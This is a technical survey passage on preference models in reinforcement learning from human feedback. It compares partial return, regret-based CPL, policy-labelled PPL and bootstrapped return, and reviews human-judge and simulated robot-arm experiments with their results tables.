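A reward-model baseline can do well with regret labels, so its success isn't evidence that judges follow partial return. Knox and colleagues interpret the success of language-model training in the same way. Accurate predictions of the judges' choices don't show which model the judges follow either, because any choices that follow regret also follow partial return for a different reward, the optimal advantage. Researchers need a task whose true reward they know to tell the two models apart.

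This also affects comparisons between CPL and P-IQL. If the labels come from regret, P-IQL's reward network can learn a strongly shaped reward despite assuming the wrong preference model. If CPL does better, it might then be because it avoids reinforcement learning. If the tasks have a fixed length, P-IQL also avoids the bias about finishing.

The opposite mistake, assuming regret when judges follow partial return, can do more damage. Marklund and Van Roy give an example with a good state and a bad state. In the good state, the reward is slightly below zero for staying and zero for moving to the bad state, where every action has a reward of −1. Judges who compare single steps by partial return prefer moving to staying. A learner that assumes regret treats this preference as evidence that moving is the better decision, so its agent leaves the good state. CPL would make the same mistake. A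 reward-model method would learn the reward for each step, and reinforcement learning could then produce a policy that stays.

Simulations by Knox and colleagues on 100 grid worlds gave a similar result. The partial return learner did better on regret labels than the regret learner did on partial return labels, although each did best on labels from its own model. Assuming partial return may therefore be safer when nobody knows how the judges decide, as long as the data include clips that finish early.

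This doesn't extend to judges who also count the value of a clip's final state. Suppose two actions can each lead to a good or a bad state, and in most of the pairs judges see, the worse action ends in the good state and the better action in the bad one. Judges will tend to choose the worse action, and a partial return learner may then give it the higher reward. Marklund and Van Roy show that the learned reward in such cases depends on which pairs the judges see, even if they value the final states correctly.

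### From tables to neural networks

In the tests of the loop rule and the absorbing-state clips, Knox and colleagues stored a separate number for every state and action, and they could find the best policy for a learned reward almost exactly. They also computed the labels to follow regret. Large neural networks have to estimate advantages for situations they have never seen, and reinforcement learning may steer an agent towards the estimates that are too high. The greedy agent has a similar weakness because it always chooses the highest estimate, even when the data contain no example of that action. The grid-world results don't show which agent these errors would affect more. A designer also couldn't check every loop in a realistic task.

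Using tables also hides how much harder the optimal advantage can be to learn than the reward. In a maze, the true reward might be −1 for every move, which a network could learn from very little data. The optimal advantage depends on the shortest route from every square, so a network would probably need many more comparisons to learn it, and a single new wall could make much of what it learned wrong.

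## Theory and test: segments produced by different policies

CPL scores an action by its optimal advantage, which measures how good the action is if the optimal policy takes over afterwards. The policies that produced the segments in a real dataset are rarely optimal, and they may differ in quality. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) object in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* that CPL treats all the segments as if they came from the optimal policy.

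Their example has two states, s₁ and s₂. A segment from a weak policy scores +10 and makes s₂ look better, while a segment from the optimal policy scores +20 and makes s₁ look better. State s₁ might lead to a shortcut along the top of the stairs, which suits a skilful vacuum but not a clumsy one. If the learner knows which policy produced which segment, the two results don't conflict. Otherwise, it attributes both segments to the optimal policy and can explain the disagreement only as randomness in the environment. It may then wrongly conclude that s₂ is better. Cho and colleagues call this error likelihood mismatch.

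If people judge segments the way CPL's preference model assumes, they score each action by its optimal Q-value no matter which policy took it, so segments from a weak policy cause no mismatch. CPL's theorem doesn't require good behaviour in the data either. The mismatch arises only if people's judgments also reflect what the policy that produced the segment would do next.

### Regret with the behaviour policy included

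Cho and colleagues build this into their definition of regret, called behaviour regret here to keep it apart from the regret used so far:

$$\text{Reg}^{\pi}(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The optimal policy still sets the standard, but the Q-value now assumes that the behaviour policy π continues after the action. Negating behaviour regret and splitting it in two gives

$$Q^{\pi} - V^* = (Q^* - V^*) - (Q^* - Q^{\pi})$$

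The first bracket is the optimal advantage, which equals α log π* in the maximum-entropy setting. The second is the cost of letting π continue. To find it, suppose the agent uses π for a single choice in state s and behaves optimally afterwards. Since Q* = V* + α log π*, its expected value, including the entropy bonus, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q^*(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a|s)\right] = V^*(s) - \alpha\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|s)\big)$$

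Each choice made by π therefore costs α times its KL divergence from the optimal policy in that state. Adding up these costs over all later states gives the policy form of behaviour regret:

$$-\text{Reg}^{\pi}(s,a) = \alpha\left(\log\pi^*(a|s) - \bar D(\pi\|\pi^*; s,a)\right), \qquad \bar D = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{l\ge 1}\gamma^l D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_l)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|s_l)\big)\right]$$

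Cho and colleagues call D̄ the sequential forward KL divergence. They prove the identity differently, by showing that both sides satisfy the same equation, which has only one solution.

Suppose α and γ are both 1 and the optimal policy moves towards the dock with probability 0.88 from every square. A policy that chooses its direction by coin flip has a KL divergence of 0.43 from the optimal policy. If the coin-flipping vacuum moves towards the dock, it scores −0.13 for that move and about −2.17 for the five moves that follow, or −2.3 in total. A move away from the dock by the optimal policy scores −2.13, so it ranks above the coin-flipping vacuum's move towards the dock.

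Behaviour regret also counts the same future moves several times, whereas ordinary regret counts each shortfall once. In a clip of the coin-flipping vacuum's first three moves, the behaviour regret score subtracts the penalty for five later moves for the first action, four for the second and three for the third. It therefore subtracts 12 move penalties in total, although only five moves follow the first.

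### The loss and the policy labels

Policy-labelled preference learning (PPL) keeps CPL's logistic loss but gives each segment a score that also depends on the policy that produced it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPL}} = -\sum \log\frac{e^{S_\theta(\sigma^+,\pi^+)}}{e^{S_\theta(\sigma^+,\pi^+)} + e^{S_\theta(\sigma^-,\pi^-)}}, \qquad S_\theta(\sigma,\pi) = \sum_t \alpha\left[\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t) - \bar D(\pi\|\pi_\theta; s_t,a_t)\right]$$

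Here π⁺ and π⁻ are the policies that produced the chosen and rejected segments. The new term pulls the learned policy towards π⁺ in later states and pushes it away from π⁻.

Computing D̄ exactly would mean running the behaviour policy again from every step of every segment. Cho and colleagues instead treat the recorded segment as a single sample of what follows and average over the next L steps:

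$$\bar D \approx \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi(a_{t+l}|s_{t+l})}{\pi_\theta(a_{t+l}|s_{t+l})}$$

With L = 0, this term disappears and PPL becomes CPL. If the behaviour policy is unknown, PPL assumes a deterministic policy that would always have taken the recorded actions. The score then contains only the learned policy's log-probabilities.

These shortcuts greatly reduce the label's effect on training. The behaviour policy's probabilities don't change during training, so in the sampled formula they only add a fixed number to each comparison. With deterministic labels, that number disappears and PPL becomes CPL with different weights. The first action in a segment counts once, the weight rises over the next L actions, and every action after that counts twice. For long segments, this is close to doubling CPL's temperature α. Cho and colleagues also give a version that uses the full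 KL divergence at each recorded state, where the label has more influence because the learner can compare whole action distributions.

### Tests on a simulated robot arm

Cho and colleagues tested PPL on six tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm opens doors, presses buttons and moves objects. Their homogeneous datasets came from policies that succeeded about 50% of the time, and the heterogeneous ones also included behaviour from policies that succeeded 20% of the time. They compared every pair of 64-step segments in the dense condition and used each segment in only one comparison in the sparse condition.

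Cho and colleagues computed the labels without human judges. They trained an agent that always succeeded and used its critic to estimate the regret of each segment. The baselines were CPL, P-IQL and supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the preferred segments. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the six tasks. The rate for each task is the best average that four training runs reached.

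| Dataset | Fine-tuning | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous, dense | 58 | 63 | 51 | 68 |
| Homogeneous, sparse | 55 | 69 | 51 | 72 |
| Heterogeneous, dense | 43 | 52 | 34 | 57 |
| Heterogeneous, sparse | 44 | 58 | 40 | 66 |

PPL has the highest average on every dataset and uses about 6% as many parameters as P-IQL. Its lead over CPL grows from 17–21 points on homogeneous data to 23–26 points on heterogeneous data, as the theory predicts. But most of the lead is already present on homogeneous data, where all the behaviour is of similar quality, so confusion between good and bad policies can't be the main reason.

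The results behind these averages also vary widely by task. In bin picking with homogeneous, dense data, PPL succeeded 84% of the time and CPL 23%, but in plate sliding CPL was slightly ahead on both homogeneous datasets. P-IQL beat PPL in 10 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset, including all four for door opening. PPL collected the highest reward in door opening but had a fairly low success rate, which Cho and colleagues attribute to flaws in the benchmark's reward function.

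PPL's advantage over CPL nearly vanishes on the datasets that Hejna and colleagues used for CPL. PPL averaged 65% on the dense data and 63% on the sparse data, compared with 64% and 62% when Cho and colleagues reran CPL. Unlike the original datasets, the new ones include what happened after a success. Their labels may also be noisier, because Cho and colleagues didn't retrain the critic on the recorded behaviour. They also list dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, only for the CPL rerun. CPL did worse than plain imitation on all four new datasets, so something about this set-up seems to have suited it badly.

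If the critic's estimates assume that its own successful agent takes over after each action, as the procedure suggests, then the labels follow CPL's preference model and don't depend on which policy produced the segment. In that case, PPL's better results wouldn't show that its account of the judge is right.

The ablation with deterministic labels helps separate the possible causes of the gain. On homogeneous data, replacing the true policy labels with deterministic ones reduced performance only slightly. The deterministic version has no information that CPL lacks, so most of the gain there must come from the changed weights. Running CPL at a higher temperature would be a simple check. On heterogeneous data, the same replacement reduced performance substantially, which is the study's best evidence that policy labels themselves can help.

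Policy labels are easy to obtain online because the system has just run the policy. Cho and colleagues tested an online version on five of the tasks. In each round, it compared segments from the newest policy with segments from one of the last 25 policies. The method performed about as well as PEBBLE, a reward-model method that first explores without any reward, and used 9% as many parameters. But results depended heavily on which segments the system chose to compare. The test also didn't include CPL as a baseline, so it doesn't show how much the labels contributed.

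### What a judge can know from a clip

The learner uses policy labels that the judge doesn't see. Suppose a judge compares two identical clips of one move towards the dock, one from the optimal policy and the other from the coin-flipping vacuum with five moves left. Their scores are −0.13 and −2.3, so PPL predicts a 90% chance that the judge prefers the first, even though the judge can't tell them apart.

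A longer segment may reveal how competent a policy is, and a judge who has watched the same policy for an hour will have some idea of what it does next. The judge's choices then depend on what they believe about the policy, as in the model by Dandekar and colleagues, and that belief may be wrong. Later studies test such beliefs directly. The original regret model by Knox and colleagues doesn't require judges to know which policy made a decision.

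*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the PPL paper, adapts PPL to language models. It narrows the original argument by acknowledging that mismatch from uncertain transitions doesn't arise in deterministic settings. Text generation is deterministic in this sense, because the next state is the existing text plus whatever the model adds. Robot simulators such as MetaWorld are also close to deterministic, which is another reason to doubt that mismatch explains most of PPL's gain.

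Kim and colleagues instead defend behaviour regret by arguing that people imagine how unfinished behaviour will continue. In their example, an optimistic viewer prefers an incomplete path that could lead to the best outcome, while a pessimistic viewer of the same recorded behaviour may prefer the alternative. This is a good argument for including the viewer's expectations in the preference model, but Kim and colleagues' formula, like PPL's, uses the policy that produced the behaviour.

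### Judges who make their own forecast

Marklund and Van Roy put those expectations into the formula. In their bootstrapped return model, the score of a segment that ends in state sₙ is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_n)$$

where V is the judge's own estimate of future reward, which may be wrong. The proposal by Assmus and colleagues is similar, but it assumes that judges correctly predict the policy they are watching. The main models differ in what they assume a judge imagines:

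| Model | Score | What the judge imagines |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Sum of r | Nothing beyond the segment |
| Regret (CPL) | Sum of Q* − V* | The best possible behaviour after each action |
| PPL | Sum of Q^π − V* | The behaviour policy continuing after each action, compared with the best possible behaviour |
| Bootstrapped return | Sum of r, plus V(sₙ) | Whatever the judge expects after the last state |

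The bootstrapped model can separate what judges want from what they believe. If two clips end in the same state, V is the same for both, so the choice between them depends only on reward. The learner can then infer V from comparisons between clips that end in different states. In the earlier example, the judge thinks a robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right. The learner would attribute this mistake to V instead of rewarding the robot for pushing against the wall.

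Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under three conditions. First, some reward function must describe the judge's preferences between whole futures. Second, the judge must compare clips by imagining the futures that follow, always with the same policy and transition probabilities, though these don't have to be realistic. Third, the judge must believe that a clip's effect on the distant future fades, so the result doesn't cover a vacuum that falls downstairs and stays there. Under these conditions, if a pair of r and V reproduces all the judge's preferences, r ranks futures as the judge does.

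The test used two simulated judges on a 5×5 grid. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner, but one believed the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. The learner recovered the same reward from both sets of choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for a grid of 25 squares. Learning was slower when future value had more influence on the choices, and faster when both clips ended in the same state. The judges followed the bootstrapped formula exactly, so the simulation doesn't show whether people follow it.

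The learner can also handle some judges who don't follow the model. If they compare segments by partial return, it can set V to zero everywhere. If they compare segments by regret, it can learn the optimal advantage as a reward, as a partial return learner would, but then any false beliefs the judges hold end up in the reward.

Bootstrapped return, like the proposal by Assmus and colleagues, gives a clip credit for starting in a good position. Knox and colleagues tested a version that uses the optimal value of the last state and found that learning with the regret model did as well or better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* uses a related model that also subtracts the optimal value of the first state, which gives the negated deterministic regret formula.

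### When a reward model learns the forecast

If judges use bootstrapped return but the learner assumes they use partial return, the learned reward can include the judges' forecast of what follows the segment. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove this for comparisons between single moves from the same state, when the reward model scores states. With unlimited comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the judge's value function plus a constant.

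They show how harmful this can be with a three-state example. The agent normally waits in a common state with a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability, say 10%. A successful attempt takes it to a preparatory state with a reward of −1, from which it can move to a goal with a reward of, say, 20. After the goal, it returns to the common state. The best policy always tries to move on and earns about 1.6 per step on average.

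An accurate judge values the preparatory state 15.8 higher than the common state because the goal is one move away. The reward model learns this value as a reward. Under the learned reward, an agent that stays in the preparatory state collects 15.8 per step, while one that keeps returning to the goal averages 2.9. The trained agent therefore stays in the preparatory state and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

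The same comparisons would not mislead CPL. In the preparatory state, the judge prefers moving to the goal over staying by a margin of 2.6, so the logistic formula gives moving a 93% chance of being preferred. CPL turns that preference directly into action probabilities and learns to move to the goal. Both clips start in the same state, so the missing starting value cancels out, and CPL gets the comparison it needs as long as the forecast is accurate.

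## Studies of human judges: do people compare behaviour by regret?

The preference models differ in what they assume a judge imagines beyond the clip, so choosing between them requires experiments on people. In most of the experiments described here, researchers teach people a reward function, ask them to compare clips, and hide the reward from the learning algorithm. The researchers can then calculate each clip's partial return and regret and check which better predicts people's choices.

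### The delivery game

Knox and colleagues ran the original test in 2022, using a game in which a van moves one square at a time on a 10×10 grid. Reaching the destination gives a reward of 50, hitting a sheep gives −50, and either event ends the task. Each move subtracts 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Some squares also have a coin, which adds 1, or a roadblock, which subtracts 1. The researchers designed the game so that bad driving is easy to spot but the best route is hard to work out from most squares. This partly violates the regret model's assumption that judges recognise optimal behaviour, so the game is a fairly demanding test of the model.

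The subjects were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site, who earned $5 each. They read instructions that described rewards as dollars, drove the van around practice maps that each taught one or two rules, and played the real map twice. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips by answering "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

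The results include 50 of the 143 participants. The researchers removed 58 for low scores on a quiz about the rules, and 35 who at least once preferred a clip of the van hitting a sheep to one without a collision. Both preference models rate a collision as very bad, so the second filter doesn't obviously favour either, but the findings describe only the most careful third of participants.

These 50 people made 1,812 judgments about 1,245 different pairs. The researchers deliberately included many pairs for which the two models predict opposite choices. This helps distinguish the models efficiently, but it probably makes the gap between them larger than it would be on randomly chosen clips.

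### What predicted people's choices

The researchers first checked whether people respond to anything besides partial return. They grouped pairs of clips by their difference in partial return and looked at ΔV, the change in state value over a clip, within each group. In both groups with enough data, people tended to prefer the clip with the higher ΔV, with a correlation of at least 0.3. Partial return alone therefore can't explain their choices.

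They then measured how well each model predicted judgments not used to fit it. Each model had one adjustable number, the scale of the rewards, which determines how consistent the judges are assumed to be. The last column converts the loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to people's actual answers.

| Model | Test loss | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.693 | 50% |
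| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Three adjustable weights | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicts people's preferences better than partial return does, but neither predicts them well. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because people are inconsistent and a "same" answer can't have a loss below 0.693. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people sometimes answer at random, but adding this assumption didn't improve any of the models.

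The model in the last row scores a clip by a weighted sum of the value of its first state, its partial return and the value of its last state. Partial return corresponds to weights of 0, 1 and 0, and regret to weights of −1, 1 and 1. The weights that best fit people's choices, scaled so that the largest is 1, were −0.53, 1 and 0.94, so the regret formula is off mainly in the weight it gives to the value of the first state.

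People therefore gave almost full weight to where a clip ended, but gave where it began only about half the weight that regret requires. This puts them about midway between regret, which subtracts the full starting value, and models such as bootstrapped return, which don't subtract it at all. The fit used optimal values throughout. A judge who imagined a competent but imperfect driver might have made similar choices, so the result doesn't show that people had optimal driving in mind.

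### Policies trained on the judgments

To test whether the model that better describes the judgments also leads to better driving, Knox and colleagues divided the judgments into equal shares and trained a partial return learner and a regret learner on each share. On this map, the regret learner was near-optimal more often when shares held about 18 to 91 judgments. With 181 or more, both learners were always near-optimal, though the regret learner's average return was higher on all but three of the shares.

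The partial return learner reached this level only because the researchers collected a second round of data for it, which made up about a fifth of the judgments. This round added pairs in which only one clip reached an end, as well as the early-finishing clips described earlier. Without the early-finishing clips, that learner drove worse than a policy that moves at random. The extra data therefore helped partial return in the final comparison. But the comparison also used a single map and a reward made up of six known features, which is the kind of problem the regret algorithm could handle.

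### Judging outcomes or decisions

Nothing in the delivery game is random, so the study couldn't show whether people judge decisions or outcomes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and two colleagues, treats the outcome-based version of regret as a separate model, called change in expected return. Its score is partial return plus ΔV, which is the deterministic regret formula with the sign reversed. Without randomness, it makes the same predictions as regret.

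The two models give different scores once luck is involved. Suppose the van is on a square worth 40 and enters a tunnel that leads with equal probability to a square worth 48 or one worth 20. Ignoring any penalty for the move itself, the tunnel is worth 34 on average, so entering it is a mistake with a regret of 6 wherever the van comes out. The change in expected return is +8 if the van reaches the better square and −20 if it reaches the worse one. A clip of the van staying on the best road scores zero under both models. Someone who judges outcomes will therefore prefer the lucky tunnel clip to the road clip, while someone who judges decisions, as CPL assumes people do, will prefer the road clip.

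### Trying to change how people judge

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested whether researchers can steer people towards a chosen preference model without changing the reward. They compared each intervention with a control group. The table shows how often people chose the option that the target model ranks higher. An asterisk marks a statistically significant shift.

| Intervention | Target model | People (treated / control) | Control | Treated |
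|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3%* |
| Show the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8%* |
| Train people | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5%* |
| Train people | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4%* |
| Train, then switch games | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3%* |
| Train, then switch games | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Change the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2%* |
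| Change the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Change the question, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Change the question, random tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

**Showing the quantity.** In the first experiment, people comparing clips saw either the partial return or the regret of each one. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but most of their choices followed the number they saw. Policies trained with the matching preference model also became near-optimal more often. This is only a proof of concept, because a designer who could display these numbers would already know the reward.

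The groups also judged different mixes of clips. Pairs with an early ending made up about 46% of the partial return group's data and 41% of the regret group's, but only 21% of the control group's. This difference could explain some of the shift. The later experiments avoided this by giving every group the same 500 pairs.

The next experiment taught two groups to calculate one quantity each, using plain names such as "score so far" for partial return. Participants practised with feedback on other maps and learned which ways of judging to avoid. During the main task, they saw no numbers and had to apply the rule themselves. Both groups' judgements moved towards the quantity they had been taught.

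Afterwards, the researchers asked people how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. People can learn either rule, but regret seems closer to what they already consider right.

Closer agreement between judges and a learner's assumptions doesn't guarantee a better policy. Training people to follow regret helped the regret learner, but training them to follow partial return didn't help the partial return learner, which often failed. The researchers suspected that the random clips included too few early endings. When they added 50 pairs that included early endings, with computed labels, the learner's results improved. The partial return learner also did well on labels from people trained to follow regret, possibly because it had learned the optimal advantage as its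 reward.

Filtering is a weakness here too. The researchers excluded and replaced 9 of 19 people in the control group and 9 of 19 in the partial return group, but only 1 of 11 in the regret group. Such uneven exclusions can make the groups differ even though people were randomly assigned to them.

Real annotators would have to apply their training to a task whose reward nobody has written down. To approximate this, the researchers trained people on the delivery game, then had them judge a game with different rewards, in which a spaceship travels to Earth through asteroid fields. The partial return training carried over, but the regret training had no measurable effect. People in the regret group found it harder to stay focused and rated themselves as worse at working out the quantity they had been taught, though they agreed more with their rule. The researchers blame fatigue and suggest teaching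 regret as an intuition instead of a calculation.

They also point out that untrained people already followed regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement. By their loss measure, the control group fitted regret better than the trained group fitted partial return. By accuracy, the control group did worse, at 73% against 86% for the trained group.

The simplest intervention replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with another question. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people about 10 percentage points towards partial return, but asking which "reflects better decision-making" had no clear effect. Policies trained on the answers were near-optimal more often with both new questions. For the decision-making question, which was meant to encourage comparison by regret, this improvement may be due to chance differences between groups of nine people, because their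 judgments hardly changed.

The final experiment added tunnels with random exits to the delivery game. A question about decision-making did not produce a significant shift towards its target, and neither did "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which the researchers chose to encourage people to think about change in expected return. The second question unexpectedly made people's choices fit regret significantly better, but this is weak evidence because it is one result among many statistical comparisons.

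The significance tests in the later experiments also treat each judgment as independent, although each person made about 50. With nine or ten people per group, a few with unusual habits could produce a difference that looks reliable. This could explain the small shifts towards partial return, but the large ones are hard to account for this way.

### How people judge without instructions

The control groups are better evidence of what people do by default. In the three later experiments without randomness, untrained people made the choice that regret predicts 69% to 73% of the time, and the choice that partial return predicts 54% to 60% of the time. They did so even though the practice sessions had shown them the running score, which should, if anything, have nudged them towards partial return. But the instructions also told them that the aim was to maximise profit, which gave them a reason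 to think about what would happen after the clip.

These figures don't show that people compare behaviour with the best possible alternative. In all the later experiments, both clips in a pair began on the same square, so the starting value cancels out. Without randomness, comparing the clips by regret is then the same as comparing them by partial return plus the value of the last state. Any model that adds an accurate forecast of optimal behaviour to partial return would make the same predictions. Of these experiments, only the 2022 study measured how much weight people give to the starting value, and it found about half the weight that regret requires.

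Untrained people's choices in the tunnel game matched change in expected return 68% of the time and regret 66% of the time. These results give no clear evidence for CPL's assumption that people judge decisions rather than outcomes when luck matters. The distinction between decisions and outcomes matters less in the nearly deterministic simulators used to test CPL.

Several rival models haven't had a comparable test. One is bootstrapped return, which Marklund and colleagues use and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave to future work. Another, proposed by Assmus and colleagues, allows the judge's forecast of the current policy to be wrong by a limited amount, which seems realistic. To test it against regret, researchers would need clips from policies of different quality and judges who know which policy they are watching.

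### What judges believe about the agent

Dandekar and colleagues studied these expectations directly. Their belief-based preference model puts the following score into the usual logistic formula:

$$S(\sigma) = \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t,a_t)$$

Here π_belief is the policy the judge expects the agent to follow after training, and α sets how consistent the judge is. A higher α means fewer errors, unlike the temperature in CPL. If the judge expects optimal behaviour, the score is the same as in the regret model.

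To test whether such beliefs matter, the team recruited 259 people to watch videos from CARLA, a driving simulator. One group first saw the car drive well and overtake safely, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives along the same route. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. For example, one might overtake a slow vehicle while the other stayed behind it.

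After attention checks, 146 people remained, and the researchers randomly removed eight to leave 46 in each group. People who had seen the crashes gave more cautious answers than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If you picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crashes would have the more cautious average about 66% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

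Partial return and the standard regret model both predict no effect, because the videos changed neither the clips being compared nor the best possible driving. To check that the videos had changed beliefs, the researchers asked which skills the car still needed to learn and had GPT-4 rate the answers. GPT-4 gave lower ratings to the answers of people who had seen the crashes. But watching a crash may also have made people value safety more, whatever they thought of the car, and this check doesn't rule that out.

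The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, so the results may not apply to close calls. The study also didn't fit the belief-based formula to people's choices, so it supports the general idea that expectations matter but doesn't show that this formula describes those choices better than other models that include a forecast. The study's main strength is its task. Most participants had years of driving experience, and driving videos are much closer to realistic behaviour than three moves on a grid.

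### When regret labels train a worse policy

The cliff-road example from Dandekar and colleagues showed that regret labels can make a policy worse if the trained agent is imperfect. Suppose an agent can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a risky route to a second choice between an action worth 10 and one worth −10. An optimal agent would pick the 10, so a regret judge prefers the risky route. But if the trained agent will pick the wrong action 60% of the time, the risky route is worth −2 on average, and the judge's label makes the policy worse. This problem arises only if training can't correct the later mistake.

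The paper limits how much harm a wrong belief can do. Let δ be the error in the judge's Q-value for one action in one state, compared with the ideal belief. Then

$$J(\pi_\delta) \ge J(\pi^*_{\text{post}}) - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

Here π_δ is the policy trained on this judge's labels, and π*_post is the best policy that any set of labels for the same clips could produce. The proof assumes one-step clips, error-free choices, and a policy that can choose separately in each state and matches every label.

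The error matters only if it makes a worse action look like the best one. The agent then loses at most δ on each visit to that state, and the discounted number of visits is at most 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and δ = 2, the total loss is at most 20. The bound is tighter if the trained agent rarely reaches the state. If it spends only 5% of its discounted time there, the loss is at most 1.

When a judge makes several errors, the paper replaces δ with the largest one. This can understate the loss if two of the errors are about the same state. Underrating the best action by 1 and overrating another by 1 can make the other action look better even if it is almost 2 worse. The version that accounts for visits adds up the losses from different states, which is more informative when a judge is wrong about many of them.

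The team also ran a simulation on a 7×7 grid with cliffs, where the agent made a random move with a fixed probability. They computed the labels for a simulated judge who assumed either the correct probability or a wrong one, then used CPL to train the agent on comparisons of 100 random trajectories. The table compares the agent's returns when the judge assumed no random moves, as in the regret model, with its returns when the judge assumed the correct probability.

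| Agent's rate of random moves | Judge assumes none | Judge assumes the correct rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

The correct belief helped very clumsy agents a little; without it, they learned to walk near the cliffs and often fell. But at a 10% rate it did worse, which the theory doesn't explain. Underestimating a good agent did much more harm. When the agent made no random moves but the judge assumed that it did, the return fell from 7.92 to between 1.71 and 3.49. In this test, at least, assuming optimal behaviour was usually reasonable.

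### What it can mean to say that people follow regret

If a short course or a number on the screen can change how people judge, the regret model describes how people answer in a particular setting, not a fixed law of human psychology. That setting includes the question, the clips, the training and what people think of the agent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite earlier work in which annotators changed their answers when they believed the answers would shape a learning system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach the norms they wanted.

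The evidence supports the narrower claim that when people know the goal and nobody tells them how to judge, they usually consider where a clip leads as well as the reward it collects. Regret captures this tendency, unlike partial return. But people don't fully adjust for a good starting position, they may not separate good decisions from good luck, and their expectations of the agent can affect their choices.

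A designer who plans to use CPL could also train annotators to judge decisions, as the regret model assumes they do. The question is then how well they follow that instruction. The experiments could measure this because the researchers had taught everyone the reward. In a real project, the reward is unknown, so nobody can calculate the correct regret or grade annotators' practice answers on the actual task. Benchmark labels from a single annotator who follows a rule can show how an algorithm performs on such labels, but not how people in general judge.

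Instructions also give designers influence over what the machine learns. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators a representative sample of the agent's current behaviour, including its failures, so that their expectations are accurate. They warn that showing only flattering clips would manipulate the annotators.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate datasets for different preference models, since partial return labels can show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while regret labels can show that buying the ticket was a mistake. Questions about immediate outcomes would suit IPL, and questions about decisions would suit CPL. But rewording the question has so far worked only for immediate outcomes, so designers who want regret labels may have to rely on people's existing habits or on longer training.

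## Experiments with computed labels: simulated robots

In most tests of CPL and IPL on simulated robots, a program rather than a person labels the comparisons. Researchers know the simulator's true reward, so they can use a formula to label millions of pairs with almost no effort, and they can count how often the trained robot succeeds. But they also choose the formula. If it is based on regret, the labels match CPL's assumption about how people choose exactly, although real people's choices match it only partly.

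### CPL on six robot-arm tasks

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks from MetaWorld, the robot-arm benchmark that Cho and colleagues later used for PPL. For each task, they trained a policy, aiming for a success rate of about 50%, and recorded 2,500 attempts with random noise added to its actions. Success rates in the recordings ranged from 16% for button pressing to 60% for drawer opening. The researchers then cut random 64-step segments from the recordings.

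To label the segments, they trained an expert that always succeeded, used its critic to estimate V*, and applied the deterministic regret formula. They also tried three other estimates of regret, including the sum of Q* − V* over every step. All four are equivalent in theory but gave different results in practice, and the team kept the one that usually matched the others best. Regret was hard to compute accurately even with the true reward and an expert that never failed.

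The dense datasets had 2,500 segments and a label for every pair, or about 3.1 million comparisons. The sparse datasets had 20,000 segments but used each one only once, which gave 10,000 comparisons. The policy received either the robot's state as a list of numbers or a 64×64-pixel image.

The table gives success rates in per cent, with P-IQL first and CPL second. The rates come from an early version of the paper by Hejna and colleagues, and the averages are calculated from the task results.

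| Task | States, dense | States, sparse | Images, dense | Images, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 70.6 / 80.0 | 75.0 / 83.2 | 83.7 / 80.0 | 80.0 / 78.5 |
| Button press | 16.2 / 24.5 | 19.5 / 29.8 | 22.1 / 27.5 | 27.2 / 31.3 |
| Door open | 69.0 / 80.0 | 79.0 / 77.9 | 68.0 / 73.6 | 74.8 / 70.2 |
| Drawer open | 71.1 / 83.6 | 76.2 / 79.1 | 76.0 / 80.3 | 80.3 / 79.5 |
| Plate slide | 49.6 / 61.1 | 55.5 / 56.4 | 51.2 / 57.3 | 54.8 / 61.0 |
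| Sweep into | 60.6 / 70.4 | 73.4 / 81.2 | 67.7 / 68.3 | 72.5 / 72.0 |
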